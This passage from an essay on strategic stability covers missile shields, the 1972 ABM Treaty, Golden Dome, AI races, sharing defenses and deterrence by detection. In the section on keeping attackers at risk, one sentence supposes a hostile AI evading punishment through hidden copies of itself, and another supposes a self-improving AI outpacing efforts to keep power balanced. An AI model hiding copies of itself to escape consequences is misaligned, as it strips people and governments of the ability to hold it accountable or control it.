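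The shield barely helps against a rival's first strike, but it stops all of the rival's retaliation if its owner strikes first. It therefore looks to the rival like preparation for a surprise attack, even though its owner sees it as insurance. The rival can restore its ability to retaliate by building another 1,000 warheads, but a war it started would then be about twice as destructive as before.

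The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) therefore banned any defense of a whole country. Each side could protect its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a protocol signed in 1974 cut this to one of the two sites. The treaty also banned interceptors based in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile launchers, and barred both sides from giving anti-missile systems to other countries. Each side could use its own means, such as satellites, to check the other's compliance, and both promised not to interfere with these checks or hide anything from them. The United States announced its withdrawal in December 2001.

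### The years before a shield is ready

The transition is the dangerous period, because a rival may expect to be weaker later than it is now. In *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, a RAND study of President Reagan's plan for a nationwide missile shield, Kent and DeValk (1986) found that neither superpower need ever have a great incentive to strike first if the shields could survive an attack. A stable transition was less likely if the shields were vulnerable, or if both sides kept adding missiles accurate enough to destroy silos without protecting their own.

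Four years later, Kent and Thaler were more pessimistic in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (1990). They concluded that a nationwide shield on either side would generally make a first strike more tempting. A small shield might stop accidental launches or a third country's attack without adding to that temptation, but they thought even the first phase of the American plan was probably too big. They also considered bombers critical to any move toward a world that favors defense, presumably because a missile shield doesn't stop aircraft.

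Golden Dome raises the same problem, and its final scope is less certain. General Guetlein said in September that the first stage, due by 2028, will protect against rogue states and surprise attacks on the country's leaders, according to Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). That sounds close to the small shield that Kent and Thaler thought might be safe. But the second stage, due by 2035, relies on new technologies, and the president's order also covers attacks by Russia and China. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, argue that rivals will respond to what a shield might become, so even one that doesn't work can start an arms race. They also argue that destroying missiles during launch would make crises faster, more automated and more prone to mistakes.

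Rivals can also misjudge a shield badly. *Golden Dome for America and its Impact on Nuclear Strategic Stability* (Ayala Arboleda and Sooi, 2026) reports that experts in China have simulated the United States using Starlink to intercept hundreds of Chinese missiles, an analysis that most foreign specialists dismiss. Starlink is one of Buterin's main examples of resilient infrastructure. If a rival can mistake an internet service for a missile shield, choosing harmless technologies won't always prevent alarm. Grego was among the speakers whose views the article reports, so the article is not fully independent of her views.

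Peters (2026) makes the opposing case in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Peters argues that a shield would stop a handful of missiles, so an attacker would have to "go big" and face massive retaliation, or not attack at all. He also thinks mutual vulnerability cannot work among three large nuclear powers, since any two could combine against the third. He notes that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the first 15 years of the Cold War, despite its clear advantage, and denies that the US withdrawal from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty caused an arms race.

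American restraint in the 1950s is real evidence, but stability also depends on what Russian and Chinese leaders expect, and they won't necessarily trust that precedent. On the arms race, both sides are partly right. Russia announced several new types of weapon in 2018, which President Putin linked to the American withdrawal. But the number of deployed long-range warheads did not surge, and a separate treaty, New START, capped it from 2011. That treaty expired this February, so nothing now legally prevents the response in the last column of the table. Peters also accepts that a country able both to strike first and to survive retaliation may seem highly threatening to others, and that stability may require political action as well as weapons.

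AI could make these fears more reasonable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought in which the leading country uses AI to develop both defenses against nuclear weapons and cyberattacks that disable its rivals' retaliation. One version imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, which would reverse the cost disadvantage defenders face today. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats the possibility of such a lasting advantage as deeply uncertain, but warns that foreign governments may still fear for their survival. AI is also much harder to count or measure than missiles and aircraft, so governments are likely to disagree about who is ahead, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

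### Who hardens, and when

If the major powers harden the same domains at about the same pace, a balance among several of them is the most likely result. Clean air in every large country would make pathogens less useful to all of them, and more secure software everywhere would ease fears that an intruder could disable a country's command of its weapons. Ayala Arboleda and Sooi suggest that even missile defense might become easier to limit if China had a network like America's, since each country would then want to protect its early-warning satellites. But if all sides had effective shields, small countries that rely on a nuclear ally would again have to worry about neighbors with large armies. A stable balance would protect dictatorships as well as free countries, so it would achieve only part of what Buterin hopes for.

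If one side hardens well before the others, the danger of a preemptive attack is highest while it is still building its defenses. Such an attack is unlikely to be nuclear. Suppose a government rates permanent domination by a rival as a loss of 100 and a nuclear war as a loss of 80. It would start the war only if it thought domination more than 80% likely. If sabotage were certain to work and meant a loss of only 10, it would be worthwhile once the chance of domination passed 10%. Attacks on satellites, data centers or factories are therefore more plausible than a missile launch, although they could escalate into one.

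So far, rivals seem to respond to missile shields by building new weapons, which restores the balance at greater expense. If AI speeds up the leader's defenses, rivals may not have time to do that, and central control becomes the most likely result. Buterin doubts that a balance among many AI systems would maintain itself, partly because of his experience with Ethereum. One program once ran more than 70% of the network, and the community had to make a deliberate effort to bring that below 45%. An AI that could improve itself might pull ahead too fast for any such effort.

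When every power stays exposed in one domain, the result depends on who can attack. Only states have nuclear missiles, so deterrence has kept a balance, if a frightening one. Biology would be much less stable if small groups could make pathogens, because the attackers might have no territory to threaten and might never be identified. Frightened governments would probably watch laboratories and citizens more closely, and people might accept a protector with very wide powers. Shared exposure in biology therefore favors central control, even though no rival has gained an advantage.

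### Sharing the defenses

Open sharing is the remedy that fits d/acc best, because it can turn one country's head start into protection for everyone. It works well for vaccine recipes, filter designs and software repairs, which other countries can copy and which don't protect an aggressor from retaliation once its victims have them too. In the wall story, sharing would mean helping Stateground protect its people against disease, but only if Countryland protected its own people as well. Otherwise the help would remove Stateground's last reason not to attack.

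Sharing works much less well for missile shields. Reagan offered to share his with the Soviet Union, but at a 1986 summit Mikhail Gorbachev said he couldn't take the offer seriously because the United States wouldn't even share dairy equipment. The 1972 treaty had also barred transfers, because a shield given to allies covers more territory and looks more threatening to the other side. AI tools fall between these cases, since the same program can help both attackers and defenders find flaws, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

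Countries that depend on a foreign supplier for their defenses also have to trust its government. According to Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) treats that order as the closing of a chokepoint, because a few companies in a few countries supply the strongest AI. A foreign hospital that relied on those models to find flaws in its software would have lost access to them overnight. Published models and tools avoid this risk, but the paper notes that cyber defense also depends on building and managing skilled organizations, and that the costs of doing so fall unevenly. A poor country could receive the same software as a rich one and remain far more exposed.

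### Keeping attackers at risk

The other remedy is to make attackers expect to be caught. The security analyst David Bianco argued that intruders face a dilemma of their own, because they have to avoid notice at every step while the defender needs to spot only one. This reverses the usual "defender's dilemma," in which the attacker has to succeed only once. If each of 20 steps carries an independent 5% chance of detection, the chance that the defender notices at least one is 64%.

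Detection deters attackers only if they face consequences. An attack that gains 10 if the attacker goes unidentified and loses 40 if the defender identifies them stops being worthwhile once the chance of identification exceeds 20%. Governments can increase the penalty through sanctions, retaliation or exclusion from trade, and can make peace more valuable by giving rivals more to lose. By this argument, many rival powers can coexist without a ruler, even in domains where attack is easy, as long as aggression is visible and carries a heavy penalty. Tools that trace an engineered pathogen to its source could therefore matter a great deal in biology, because they may be the only way to give a state that might use one the same reason for restraint as a state with nuclear missiles.

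This kind of deterrence fails against people who expect to die, and against an attack that leaves nobody able to respond. Punishment might do little to deter a hostile AI with hidden copies of itself. The sensors can also be destabilizing, because equipment that finds every attacker might also find the submarines and mobile launchers that make retaliation possible. A single government that ran all the sensors would have much of the power of Buterin's protector.

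Agreed limits on what the sensors look for would reduce both dangers. The 1972 treaty did this by having each side monitor the other with its own equipment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes something similar for AI, in which secure devices in the chips would let governments prove they were keeping an agreement. Such guarantees could cover the overall balance of power, or only a promise not to undermine another country's nuclear deterrent. The narrower promise seems easier to negotiate, since a country could make it without giving up its lead in AI. Buterin insists that any limits apply to everyone equally, and rejects the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that America win the race and then impose limits on China. A rival that expected that outcome would have a strong reason to sabotage America's effort before the race ended.

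Sharing works better for biology and ordinary software, where defenses are easy to copy and, if they spread widely, protect their owners without threatening anyone. For nuclear weapons, and for AI systems that might neutralize them, detection and agreed limits are safer than a race to build shields. Neither approach suits information defense well. Countries can share the code for Community Notes, but governments that disagree about what counts as manipulation are unlikely to agree on whom to punish for it.
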